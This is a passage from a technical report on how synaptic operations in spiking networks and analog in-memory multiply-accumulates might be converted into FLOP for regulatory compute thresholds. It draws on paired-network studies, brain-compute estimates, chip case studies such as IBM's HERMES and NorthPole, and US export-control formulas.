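where r is the share of inputs that fire at each step and T is the number of steps. In the worked layer r × T is 1, so k is 2. Over 100 steps at the same rate, r × T would be 5 and k would fall to 0.4. With only 1% of the inputs firing over 20 steps, k would be 10. A developer who adopts this method no longer needs the spike logs, because only the number of connections matters.

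*Is Conventional SNN Really Efficient?* (2023) instead treats a spiking network with T steps as comparable to a conventional network with T-bit numbers. For the worked layer, that would mean 20 bits instead of 4.4. Twenty spike slots can form 2²⁰ patterns, but a neuron that only adds up its spikes gets the same sum from every pattern with the same number of spikes, so 4.4 bits is the better figure for rate coding. The difference doesn't affect a FLOP count that treats all precisions equally, because the layer needs 10⁶ MACs either way. It would matter under a measure that counts bits, such as the "Bit Budget" that the published version, *Are Conventional SNNs Really Efficient?*, recommends in place of SynOps.

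A single pass through the matching conventional layer is a poor comparison for networks that receive new data at each step. If the 20 steps carry 20 slices of a sound recording or 20 words of text, a conventional layer has to process each one separately, which takes 20 × 10⁶ MACs, or 4 × 10⁷ FLOP. A provider has to know whether the time steps repeat one input or deliver a sequence, because this changes the FLOP count by a factor of 20.

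Kranzlmüller and colleagues study the sequence case and match networks by the number of regions into which they can divide their inputs. The maximum is 2^(T × w) regions for a spiking network with T steps and layers of w neurons, and 2^(L × w) for a conventional network with L layers. By that standard, the worked layer matches a conventional network that has 20 layers of 1,000 neurons and takes in all 20 steps at once. The first layer of that network has 2 × 10⁷ connections and the other 19 have 10⁶ each, so one pass takes 3.9 × 10⁷ MACs, or 7.8 × 10⁷ FLOP.

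These are theoretical maximums, and real networks may fall far short of them. In tests on small networks with random weights, conventional networks gained regions much faster than spiking ones as they grew wider, even though the two maximums were equal. Matching the networks by theoretical capacity would probably overrate the spiking network.

### Spiking and conventional networks at equal accuracy

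Pairs of trained networks are better evidence of how many FLOP a synaptic operation is worth. Yan and colleagues built conventional networks with low-precision inputs, matched each one with a spiking network of the same structure, and measured how often the spiking neurons fired. The table lists six of their pairs. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are image-recognition tests, and SST-2 is a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, give the value of k at which the two networks would have equal FLOP counts, first counting every conventional connection and then counting only those with non-zero inputs.

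| Test | Time steps | Accuracy, conventional / spiking | Spike rate | Energy, spiking ÷ conventional | k, all connections | k, non-zero inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 81.7% / 82.1% | 5.5% | 0.99 | 12 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 92.2% / 91.8% | 7.1% | 1.41 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 92.9% / 92.9% | 8.5% | 1.97 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 78.3% / 78.2% | 12.4% | 2.23 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
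| SST-2 | 3 | 90.1% / 89.9% | 34.0% | 1.50 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| SST-2 | 15 | 91.7% / 91.6% | 30.4% | 3.76 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

If every connection in the conventional network counts, as it does in a GPU total, k ranges from 0.4 to 12, and no single factor fits both ends. The range narrows to between 0.3 and 1.5 if only the connections with non-zero inputs count, which makes one FLOP per SynOp a fair middle value.

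This range is narrower because a nonzero rate-coded input sends between 1 and T spikes. The spiking network therefore performs between 1 and T SynOps where the conventional network performs one MAC, which puts k between 2/T and 2. The upper limit of 2 applies when every active input needs only one spike. These results cover only inference, and no comparable set of pairs appears to exist for training compute. The same reasoning applies to the forward pass during training, but not to the learning rule.

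The energy column shows that the spiking networks seldom saved energy. In the model that Yan and colleagues use for typical neuromorphic hardware, a spiking network with one time step uses less energy than its conventional equivalent only if its spike rate is below about 30%. The limit falls to about 8% at three steps and 5.7% at five. They estimate that a spiking version of the language model Llama-2 7B with 15 steps uses 3.8 times as much energy as the conventional version.

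*Are SNNs really more energy-efficient than ANNs?* (Dampfhoffer et al.) gives the break-even point in spikes per synapse, which is the same quantity as SynOps per connection. Spiking networks could compete below a limit of 0.15 to 1.38, depending on how efficient the conventional hardware was. The worked layer, with one SynOp per connection, would beat only the less efficient conventional designs. *Sustainable AI* (2025) also finds that well-optimised conventional networks are usually more efficient, except when the spiking network has few time steps and far fewer than one spike per synapse.

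Lemaire, Castagnetti, Novac and colleagues (2022) were more positive about spiking networks, estimating that theirs were 6 to 8 times more efficient than conventional counterparts on static, changing and event-based data. Some of the disagreement comes from different hardware assumptions. In 12 of their pairs, Yan and colleagues changed only the energy needed to move a bit as a spike, relative to moving it in a continuous stream. When both took the same energy, the spiking network used less energy overall in all 12 pairs. When moving a bit as a spike took 12 times as much energy, which they consider typical, the spiking network used less in only one pair, and at 64 times it used less in none. The networks and their spikes were the same throughout, so a break-even point is weak evidence of how much computation took place.

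How a network encodes information also affects the result. In time-to-first-spike coding, a neuron represents a number by when it fires, so each active input sends exactly one spike. With this coding, Yan and colleagues found that the spiking network used less energy than the network it was matched with in 7 of 12 cases. *It's time to spike*, a post by researchers who train such networks, reports fewer than 0.3 spikes per neuron at the accuracy of conventional networks. A time-coded network can thus produce the same output as a rate-coded one with far fewer SynOps. With a fixed k, its FLOP count would be lower, although it is no less capable.

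### The cost of simulating the network on a GPU

Another way to price the result is to ask how many FLOP a GPU would need to run the same spiking network. If the software processes every connection at every step, the answer is twice the dense count:

FLOP = 2 × connections × time steps

which gives 2 × 10⁶ × 20, or 4 × 10⁷, for the worked layer. This is 40 FLOP per SynOp. If the GPU also trained the network with surrogate gradients, it would perform three times as many.

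The strongest reason to use this figure is that many spiking networks already have dense FLOP totals. If two developers train the same network, one on GPUs and one on a spiking chip, a dense count gives both the same forward-pass total. Their models are equally capable, so a regulator might reasonably want them to report the same number.

However, the figure includes work that the spiking chip is designed to avoid. If the share of inputs that fire drops from 5% to 1%, the chip performs a fifth of the SynOps but the simulated cost stays the same, so k rises from 40 to 200. The count also depends on the time step the programmer chooses. Halving the step doubles the FLOP needed to simulate the same second of activity, without necessarily improving the result. Bouvier and colleagues note that a simulator can do less work than the dense method by updating only the neurons that receive spikes,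 although general-purpose hardware cannot fully exploit this.

### The brain-derived factor

The highest values of k come from estimates of the human brain's computing power. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith starts from the number of spikes that pass through synapses each second. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives an average of about 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second, the biological counterpart of SynOps per second. Carlsmith then multiplies by the number of FLOP needed to capture what each event does, using a range of 1 to 100.

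The argument for the lower end is the same as for k = 1 on a chip. A spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's potential, which takes one addition. Carlsmith thinks an 8-bit addition would be precise enough, because the estimates he cites for the resolution of synapses and membrane potentials are all below 8 bits.

The upper end allows for details that a single addition omits. The flow of charge through a real synapse rises and decays over about 20 milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP for this effect alone. Two of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought a model could summarise the effect simply or leave it out. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used 1,000 calculations per event to cover interactions in the neuron's branches. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone*, the neuroscientist finds thousands of FLOP per event very strange, partly because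 a synapse has a limited number of mechanisms, each somewhat random.

For the example layer, the range gives 10⁶ to 10⁸ FLOP. The upper figure makes little sense for a digital chip, because its designers know exactly what happens when a spike arrives. A standard synaptic operation is one addition, so the other 99 FLOP would represent biological processes that the chip lacks. Some chips do simulate a synapse's gradual decay, but a developer can count those operations directly.

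### Testing the factor on a human lifetime

A brain-derived factor allows a rough test of how compute thresholds relate to ability. A 32-year-old has lived about a billion seconds and has had between 10²² and 10²⁴ spikes pass through their synapses.

| FLOP per event | Lifetime total | Compared with the EU threshold of 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²² to 10²⁴ | 10 to 1,000 times below |
| 100 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | From 10 times below to 10 times above |

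With k = 1, an adult's lifetime brain activity would total less than the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Reaching the threshold would take a k between 10 and 1,000. A count of simple events can therefore be low even for a system with very general abilities. If engineers ever built a spiking machine that learned as efficiently as a person, it could go unflagged with k = 1.

That is weak evidence for choosing such a factor. A lifetime total mixes learning with everything else the brain does, and it leaves out the work of changing the synapses. It also doesn't count evolution's contribution to the brain people are born with. The EU threshold reflects how much computation conventional models needed to reach high capability, and those models learn from far more text than a person could read. Existing spiking networks are far less capable than the brain, so multiplying their SynOps by 100 would credit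 them with an efficiency they have not shown.

The estimate of brain activity is uncertain. An average of 10 spikes per synapse per second, which Carlsmith considers possible but less likely, would raise the upper totals tenfold. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for simulating the brain as a spiking network, 10²² for including its electrical behaviour in detail and 10²⁵ for including its chemistry. Over a billion seconds, these rates give totals of 10²⁷, 10³¹ and 10³⁴ FLOP. A developer could therefore justify very different conversion factors by choosing the level of detail.

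Carlsmith warns against reading his figures as the brain's equivalent in FLOP. He compares this to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. We can work out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge that does the same job, but the question of equivalence has no single answer without specifying what the bricks are for.

### Matching the factor to its purpose

Theory does not supply the missing factor either. *On the computational power and complexity of Spiking Neural Networks* (Kwisthout and Donselaar, 2020) measures a spiking network's resources as time steps, network size and number of spikes. Like most theories of computational complexity, it describes how these resources grow with problem size and ignores constant multiples, so it gives no basis for choosing between a factor of 1 and a factor of 100. The developer has to decide what the converted figure is for.

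To follow the law as closely as possible, it is best to count one operation for each binary SynOp, two for each graded SynOp, and the actual number for neuron updates. This fits the current wording of California's law. Under the purposive reading of the AI Act, one FLOP per addition also requires the fewest assumptions. None of the legal texts mentions weighting the count by energy per operation, and the Commission's equal-precision rule points against a discount for low bit width. Using either adjustment to bring a model below the threshold would be hard to defend.

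If the aim is comparability with GPU training, the right figure depends on which GPU-trained model is the comparison. A competitor that trained the same spiking network on GPUs would report the dense simulation count, including the backward pass. A competitor that trained an ordinary model to do the same job would report something closer to the count for the matching conventional layer. *Eflop* (Narduzzi, Zenke and Liu, 2025) proposes a cost metric that accounts for sparsity in both spiking and conventional networks. That would be a fairer way to compare the two designs, but regulators set the thresholds using totals that include multiplications by zero.

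If the aim is to track capability, a matched pair of networks is the best evidence, though k then varies with the network and the number of time steps. This method also requires a conventional network of equal ability, which the developer of a new general-purpose spiking model may not have. Training one just to obtain a conversion factor would take about as much compute as the threshold is meant to measure. A practical substitute is to report k = 1 as the main figure and k = 2 as a check, since 2 is the upper limit for rate-coded networks when the counts for both networks include only non-zero inputs. For a network that processes a sequence, the developer should also calculate the dense count, because the conventional alternative would have to process every step.

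## Converting analog and in-memory multiply-accumulates

A binary spike triggers only an addition, but a cell in an analog in-memory array multiplies as well as adds. Each use of a weight is therefore a full MAC, which counts as two FLOP under the usual convention. Conversion is difficult mostly because manufacturers' published figures may count reads, memory cells or single bits instead of MACs. Analog results are also noisy, and some arrays can change thousands of weights with one set of pulses.

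### How an array multiplies

An analog array stores weights as conductances. Inputs arrive as voltages on the rows, and the current through each conductance is the product of its input and weight. The currents in each column add on a shared wire, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the end of the wire measures the total and outputs it as a number.

Suppose a column has two cells with conductances of 10 and 30 microsiemens, and their inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts. The currents are 2 and 3 microamperes, so the converter measures 5 microamperes. A GPU calculates the same weighted sum with two MACs.

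*Memory Devices and A/D Interfaces* (Caselli, Debacker and Boni, 2022) describes another common scheme, in which all input pulses have the same voltage and larger numbers get longer pulses. The converter then measures total charge instead of current. The number of MACs stays the same.

### Counting a full read

IBM's HERMES chip, which Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues (2022) describe in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory*, has 64 cores that each hold a 256 × 256 grid of weights. One full read of a core performs

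256 × 256 = 65,536 MACs, or 131,072 operations.

Verhelst, Benini and Verma (2025), in *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?*, use the same convention of two operations per MAC in a survey that covers both digital and in-memory chips. For a layer with N inputs and M outputs that processes V sets of inputs, the forward pass comes to

FLOP = 2 × N × M × V

N and M should be the dimensions of the layer, which may be smaller than the array. The IBM team split one layer with 2,016 inputs and 224 outputs over eight cores. The layer has 451,584 weights, but the cores have room for 524,288, so the team filled the remaining 14% of the space with zeros. A GPU running the same layer would not need this padding, so the developer should leave it out of the count. Zero weights that belong to the model still count, as they do on a GPU.

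Le Gallo and colleagues give the chip's peak speed as 63.1 trillion operations per second, but only 16.1 trillion in a more accurate mode that reads the array four times, once for each combination of positive and negative weights and inputs. They ran all their experiments in the slower mode. The four reads together make up one pass, because each weight-input pair has only one combination of signs and contributes to only one read.

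Actual speed can be lower still. A layer of the size above took 1.52 microseconds to process one input. If the chip finishes each input before starting the next, it performs about 6 × 10¹¹ operations per second on that layer, or 7.5% of the eight cores' share of the 63.1 trillion peak. Multiplying those cores' peak speed by the running time would then overestimate the operation count by a factor of 13. Even at peak speed, one chip would need about 5,000 years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

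Digital circuits next to each array also perform some floating-point arithmetic. On the IBM chip, they convert each output to a 16-bit floating-point number, correct the converter's errors and rescale the result. This takes about six FLOP per output, which adds roughly 1,500 FLOP to each read of a core, or about 1% of the analog count. The literal reading of the AI Act leaves out the analog work, so a developer using such a chip would report about 1% of the converted figure.

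### Reads, cells and one-bit operations

Many arrays split a MAC into smaller steps. *A self-heating electrochemical cell with nine decades of programmable linear resistance* (2025) explains that in several kinds of memory, including phase-change cells and memristors, current does not rise in proportion to voltage. Designers therefore use only two input voltages, on and off, and either vary the pulse length or feed in each number one bit at a time.

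To multiply a weight of 5 by an input of 6, which is 110 in binary, the chip reads the cell three times and gets 5, 5 and 0. Digital circuits then combine the results as 4 × 5 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 0 = 30. An 8-bit input takes eight reads in this scheme, so a developer who counted every read as a full set of MACs would report eight times too many.

The weights can be split too. *A Microprocessor implemented in 65nm CMOS with Configurable and Bit-scalable Accelerator* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes a chip with an array of one-bit cells, 2,304 rows by 256 columns. A 4-bit weight takes up four neighbouring columns, and the chip feeds in the input bits one after another. Each 4-bit by 4-bit MAC needs 16 one-bit products, so four reads of the whole array produce about 2.4 million one-bit products but only 147,456 MACs.

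Some arrays can read only a few rows at once without degrading the signal, sometimes as few as four, according to Le Gallo and colleagues. At four rows per read, an array with 256 rows needs 64 reads for one pass. Multiplying the number of reads by the array size would overstate the MACs by a factor of 64.

Chipmakers and researchers often convert reported figures into one-bit operations to compare chips of different precision. In *Comprehending In-memory Computing Trends via Proper Benchmarking*, Shanbhag and Roy (2022) multiply a chip's reported figures by the number of input bits and the number of weight bits, so an 8-bit by 8-bit MAC becomes 64 one-bit MACs. They double the result if the chipmaker counted a MAC as one operation.

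The table shows how much the figures can differ when one set of 8-bit inputs passes once through a 256 × 256 array of 8-bit weights.

| What the figure counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MACs | 256 × 256 | 65,536 |
| Operations, two per MAC | 65,536 × 2 | 131,072 |
| Memory devices, four per weight | 65,536 × 4 | 262,144 |
| Products with one-bit inputs | 65,536 × 8 | 524,288 |
| One-bit MACs | 65,536 × 8 × 8 | 4,194,304 |
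| One-bit operations | 4,194,304 × 2 | 8,388,608 |

The second row gives the figure to compare with a compute threshold. One-bit normalisation multiplies the array's operation count by 64, and nobody applies it to GPU training totals. A training run of 10²⁵ one-bit operations contains only about 1.6 × 10²³ operations on 8-bit numbers, so a developer who used the normalised figure in a notification would report a model as above the EU threshold when it was far below.

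A reviewer can sometimes work out whether a chip's rating counts a multiply-accumulate (MAC) as one operation or two. Jia and colleagues rate their chip at 4.72 trillion one-bit operations per second with a 100 MHz clock. At that rating, a full read takes 25 clock cycles if a MAC counts as two operations, or 12.5 if it counts as one. Such circuits normally work in whole cycles, so the rating probably counts two. For 8-bit inputs and weights, the rating falls to about 74 billion operations per second.

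This conversion fails when a single cell holds a weight as a continuous value, because the weight then has no bit width. The IBM chip's peak is about 2,000 trillion one-bit operations per second if its weights count as 4 bits, and about 4,000 trillion if they count as 8 bits.

### The effective number of bits

An analog result is never exactly right. The effective number of bits (ENOB) states its accuracy as the number of bits an ideal digital conversion would need to have the same error. The usual formula is

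ENOB = (SNDR − 1.76) / 6.02

where SNDR, the signal-to-noise-and-distortion ratio, compares the size of the signal with the size of the error in decibels. Each additional bit halves the error, which raises the ratio by 6.02 decibels. The 1.76 comes from the sine wave that engineers use as a standard test signal.

*Temperature-Resilient Analog Neuromorphic Chip in Single-Polysilicon CMOS Technology* (2024) reports a test of arrays of 16 × 16 weights, which compared the chip's outputs for 512 sets of inputs with calculated outputs. The signal averaged 648 millivolts and the effective number of bits (ENOB) was 5.7, which implies a typical error of about 10 millivolts.

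*Machine Intelligence on Wireless Edge Networks* (2025) uses a different formula, based on how much information the noisy result contains about the exact one:

ENOB = ½ · log₂(1 + SNR)

Here SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power. For the same chip, this ratio is about 4,000, so the formula gives 6.0 bits. The difference is small, but a developer who reports an ENOB should state which formula they used.

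The bit width of the converter is a poor substitute for the ENOB. Shanbhag and Roy combine the noise of the array with that of the converter as

1/SNR_total = 1/SNR_array + 1/SNR_converter

If both ratios are 1,000, the total is 500, and the result loses half a bit compared with a perfect converter. The IBM chip has 12-bit converters, but Le Gallo and colleagues found that its accuracy matched that of a digital chip with weights of about 3 bits when one device stored each weight, and between 3 and 4 bits when two did. They programmed random weights into all 64 cores and sent 2,048 sets of inputs to each one. Their figure describes the precision of the weights, with 8-bit inputs and outputs, so it is not directly comparable with the 5.7 bits above, which describe the output.

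The source of the error varies with the type of memory. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) attributes most of the error in phase-change and resistive arrays to imprecise writing of the weights and to the converters. Arrays that add up charge on small metal capacitors have much less noise. *IMC-CLINIC* (2026) identifies the converter as the main limit on their precision and reports that measured outputs closely match bit-exact simulations. The Jia chip, which uses this method, can reproduce integer arithmetic exactly when no more than 255 rows are active, because its 8-bit converters distinguish 256 levels. With all 2,304 rows active, a column can have 2,305 different totals, so the converter has to round.

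Precision can also change over time. The conductance of a phase-change cell drifts after programming according to

G(t) = G(t₀) · (t/t₀)^(−ν)

where ν differs from cell to cell. With ν = 0.05, a conductance measured one minute after programming would be about 30% lower a day later. The chip can rescale its results to correct for the average drift, but not for the differences between cells, so the error grows.

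### Whether a 4-bit analog MAC counts in full

The European Commission's guidelines count operations equally at every floating-point precision. Under this rule, an analog MAC accurate to 4 bits would count as two FLOP, the same as a 32-bit MAC on a GPU. The rule doesn't mention analog results, so a provider could argue for a lower count.

The best technical argument for a discount is that low precision is less useful in training. Murmann (2021), in *Mixed-Signal Computing for Deep Neural Network Inference*, notes that trained networks tolerate 4 bits or fewer, while training tends to need at least 8-bit floating point. A trillion 4-bit MACs might therefore contribute less to a model's abilities than a trillion 16-bit ones.

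But there is no obvious scale for a discount. Suppose a developer wants to compare the 5.7-bit chip with an 8-bit one. Scaling by the number of bits counts each MAC as 5.7/8, or 0.71, of an 8-bit MAC. The developer could instead ask how many noisy reads it takes to match one 8-bit result. If the errors are random, averaging four reads halves them and adds one bit, so gaining 2.3 bits takes about 24 reads. Each MAC would then count as about 0.04 of an 8-bit MAC. The two methods give values that differ by a factor of 17. Because of drift, either method would also count each operation on a phase-change chip for less as the chip aged.

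Accuracy tests give little support for a large discount. When Le Gallo and colleagues ran an image classifier on the IBM chip, it scored 92.81%, compared with 93.67% in software. Weighting the chip's operations by their 3-to-4-bit precision, relative to 32 bits, would count them as about a ninth of the work for nearly the same result. However, the comparison covers only inference. The team trained the network entirely in software, adding noise to the weights to help it tolerate the chip's errors, so none of the chip's analog MACs belong in the model's training compute.

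Counting two FLOP per analog MAC is therefore more defensible, and it doesn't reward a developer for using noisier hardware. The developer should report the ENOB next to the total so that a regulator can judge how useful the operations are. To do so, the developer has to measure the ENOB, which was rare when Shanbhag and Roy reviewed the field in 2022. They found no paper that reported the accuracy of a column's output alongside its energy efficiency.

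Designers have a strong incentive to keep converter precision low. *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) notes that a converter's energy use quadruples with each additional bit once noise limits its precision. *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (2026) proposes an array design that reduces the required converter precision by 1.5 to 6 bits. A discount based on the converter's bit width would therefore give different totals for two arrays that multiply the same numbers.

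If a chip averages several reads to improve one result, the developer should count one pass and state the number of repeats. A GPU calculates the result once, which favours counting one pass, although the analog chip does perform the MACs again with each read. The Commission's exclusion for recomputed results doesn't settle this, because it covers recomputation that saves memory.

### Updating every weight at once

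In ordinary training, the change to each weight is proportional to the product of its input and the error at its output:

Δw_ij = −η · x_i · δ_j

Here x_i is the input on row i, δ_j is the error for column j, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A 256 × 256 array needs 65,536 different weight changes, all calculated from 256 inputs and 256 errors. A GPU performs one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or 131,072 FLOP in total.

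An analog array can make all the weight changes in parallel. In one widely studied scheme, the chip sends a train of short pulses along every row and every column. The larger the input or error, the more likely each time slot is to contain a pulse. A single pulse is too weak to change a cell's conductance, but a row pulse and a column pulse that arrive together shift it by a small step. If a train has 10 slots, an input of 0.5 puts a pulse in half of them on average and an error of 0.2 puts one in a fifth, so the two coincide in an average of 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 1 slot. The expected number of steps is proportional to the product of the input and the error, so the cell itself does both the multiplication and the addition.

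A developer could count this as one event, because the chip applied one set of pulses, or as N × M weight updates, which is 2 × N × M FLOP. For the example array, the first method gives 1 event and the second gives 131,072 FLOP.

Counting an update of the whole array as one event is hard to defend, because by the same logic a full read of the array would also be one event, and so would a GPU instruction that multiplies two blocks of numbers. A FLOP count measures arithmetic, and the update changes 65,536 separate weights. Counting individual conductance steps would be no better, because a longer pulse train would raise the total without necessarily changing what the network learned.

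The N × M count also agrees with the standard formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens. The chip reads the array once for the forward pass, then applies the errors to the columns and reads the rows for the backward pass, then sends the update pulses. These three stages correspond to the three MACs per weight, at 2 FLOP each, that give the 6 in the formula. Counting the update as one event instead of N × M MACs would remove about a third of the total. A model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then appear to have used 8 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

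These updates are different from the pulses that load finished weights onto a chip, which are left out of the count. The IBM chip writes each weight by sending a pulse, reading the cell and correcting the error, for up to 30 rounds. This takes up to about two million pulses per core, but it only stores numbers the team had already calculated, and GPU totals also leave out writes to memory. Some designs calculate each weight change digitally and use the array only for the forward and backward reads. For these designs, the developer counts the digital arithmetic directly and leaves out the programming pulses.

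Analog training is still far from the scale of a compute threshold. *The Future of Computing* (2019), from IBM, describes a three-layer network trained on noisy images of handwritten digits, with its weights stored in a phase-change array. The network matched the accuracy of ordinary floating-point software.

Some analog computers have no MACs to count. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes machines that solve differential equations with circuits whose voltages change continuously. It compares one with a digital program that solves the same equation in small time steps, using three operations per step. The program needs 300 operations per unit of time with steps of 0.01, and 3,000 with steps of 0.001. The analog machine produces the same curve without steps, so its converted total depends entirely on the step size the developer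 chooses. Running time is no better a measure, because the circuit can be set to run faster. The review recommends measuring the length of the curve that the solution traces, but no compute threshold uses that unit.

### NorthPole and the claim that no conversion exists

Kashif and colleagues claim that event-driven chips have no one-to-one mapping to FLOP, citing the test of IBM's NorthPole described earlier. The test is a poor example because NorthPole is a digital in-memory chip and ran a conventional language model. Its MACs need no allowance for noise, and a developer can count them as on a GPU, which gives about 6 × 10⁹ operations per token.

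The paper's figures also contradict its estimate that NorthPole's operation density is about a hundred times lower than the H100's. The table gives the speed and power the paper reports for each chip and the operation counts these imply.

| | NorthPole, per card | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1,772 | 406 |
| Operations per token | 6 × 10⁹ | 6 × 10⁹ |
| Operations per second | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 2.4 × 10¹² |
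| Power | 42 W | 700 W |
| Operations per joule | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 3.5 × 10⁹ |

A NorthPole card performs over four times as many operations per second as the H100 and about 73 times as many per joule, so neither ratio is a hundredfold reduction. Kashif and colleagues do not show how they calculated the density. Their figure is close to the energy ratio, so they may have mistaken energy savings for a reduction in operations.

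The comparison of speeds is also uneven. NorthPole handled requests in batches of 28, while the H100 ran one request at a time in its fastest-response setting, where it used about 0.24% of its peak 16-bit speed. A regulator who assumed a typical utilisation of 50% would overestimate the H100's operations by a factor of about 200. This is a good reason to count operations from the model's architecture where possible, for GPUs as well as unusual chips.

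The claim is more reasonable for chips that do run spiking networks, which have no single conversion factor. Kashif and colleagues also raise broader concerns that do not depend on NorthPole. They argue that a compute threshold can miss a capable system that needs few operations, and that weights are hard to inspect or reproduce if they keep changing after release. They propose that regulators use energy per inference and a "weight-change ratio", the share of a chip's connections that its learning rule has modified in a given period.

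This ratio could also help count learning updates. Many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag whenever a learning rule changes a connection, and the ratio comes from collecting these flags at regular intervals. If the chip logged every flag, the developer could count the updates directly. If it recorded only which connections had changed since the last check, the count would be only a lower bound, because a connection updated a thousand times would look the same as one updated once.

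## What export-control formulas show about weighting unlike operations

Governments compared unlike computers long before they set compute thresholds. The US Bureau of Industry and Security rates the speed of computers and chips to decide which ones need an export licence. To do this, it had to set the value of an integer addition relative to a floating-point one, and of an 8-bit operation relative to a 64-bit one. It has used three main formulas, plus a short-lived fourth that mentioned spiking chips by name. All four rate the peak speed of hardware, while a compute threshold applies to the total work of a training run.

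### Composite Theoretical Performance

Until 2006, the Bureau measured computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A technical note in *Category 4*, the computer chapter of the 2001 US control list, explains the calculation.

The exporter starts with the rate R of each arithmetic unit in the computer. If t is the time in microseconds that one operation takes, then

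R = 1 / t for floating-point work, using the faster of addition and multiplication

R = 1 / (3 × t) for fixed-point addition

Fixed-point numbers have a set number of digits after the point, and integers are the simplest case. A fixed-point addition therefore earned a third of the credit of a floating-point operation of the same speed. The exporter then adjusted the rate for the word length, WL, which is the number of bits in the longest number the operation takes in:

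TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96)

TP is the theoretical performance of one unit. The table gives it for a unit that performs a billion additions per second.

| Word length | Adjustment | Floating-point adder | Fixed-point adder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1.00 | 1,000 MTOPS | 333 MTOPS |
| 32 bits | 0.67 | 667 MTOPS | 222 MTOPS |
| 16 bits | 0.50 | 500 MTOPS | 167 MTOPS |
| 8 bits | 0.42 | 417 MTOPS | 139 MTOPS |

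Finally, the exporter combined the units, starting with the fastest:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

The coefficient C was 0.75 for units that shared memory. For units linked only by data channels, it fell in stages to 0.30 or less beyond the 256th unit. In 2001, exporting a computer rated at up to 6,500 MTOPS required a licence only for seven countries, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

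When a digital spiking chip adds an 8-bit weight to a 16-bit potential, this synaptic operation counts under the scheme as a 16-bit fixed-point addition, because the longer number sets the word length. A billion of these per second would rate 167 MTOPS, a third of the rating for 16-bit floating-point additions at the same speed.

The word-length adjustment became a problem once ordinary processors could split one 64-bit addition into eight 8-bit ones. A processor that does this a billion times a second performs eight billion 8-bit additions, which the formula rates at 8 × 139, or about 1,110 MTOPS. A 64-bit floating-point adder at the same clock speed is rated at only 1,000 MTOPS. If the processor can run both units together, its CTP is 1,110 + 0.75 × 1,000, or about 1,860 MTOPS. That is nearly double the rating of the floating-point unit alone, although the extra unit is useful mainly for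 sound and images.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the US government abandoned the formula partly because short-word operations made it overstate the scientific ability of cheap processors by as much as a factor of two. The formula was also difficult to calculate, and it rated clusters of off-the-shelf machines as highly as specialised supercomputers that mattered more for national security.

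### Adjusted Peak Performance

The replacement came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of what were then 40 states that coordinate export controls. Its members agreed in December 2005 to adopt Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), and the United States put it into effect in April 2006. The formula is

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

where R is each processor's peak speed in trillions of floating-point operations per second, counting only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for any other processor. The unit is the weighted teraFLOPS (WT). At the original limit of 0.75 WT, a vector computer needed a licence above a peak of about 0.83 teraFLOPS, while a computer built from ordinary processors could reach 2.5.

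Officials chose the 0.9 and 0.3 by looking at benchmarks and at how well each kind of computer ran programs the government cared about, since the arithmetic is the same on both. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the 0.3 a rough approximation of the performance observed across a representative range of applications. Officials also considered simply counting processors, or including the speed of memory and connections, but rejected these options because they were hard to define or would have required manufacturers to disclose more proprietary data.

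The officials also had to convert old limits to the new unit. For limits that existed only in American rules, they found a chip whose CTP was at the old limit, calculated its APP and rounded up. The old limit of 6 MTOPS, for example, was very close to the rating of Intel's 386 processor, whose APP rounds up to 0.00001 WT.

An integer spiking chip scores zero under APP because it performs no 64-bit floating-point operations. A literal reading of the AI Act gives the same result. The officials who designed APP deliberately excluded short and integer operations because they wanted to rank computers by their use in scientific calculation, but there is no comparable evidence that EU lawmakers meant to exclude integer training.

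APP is still used for general-purpose digital computers, and the limit had risen to 70 WT by late 2023. But APP gives no credit for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so it is a poor measure of chips for training AI models.

### The 2022 rule that named spiking units

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* created a separate control for AI chips. It scored a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), by the bit length of each operation. A chip that scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more needed a licence for export to China. A chip could reach 4,800 with 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TOPS at 16 bits.

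This rule is probably the closest any regulator has come to an official conversion for spiking and analog hardware, although it applied to chip speed and not to training. The Bureau listed "spiking units", artificial neurons and processing units that use memristors among the "primitive computational units" that an exporter had to rate. It counted 2N − 1 operations each time a unit updated an output based on N inputs, the same number that a conventional neuron without a bias performs.

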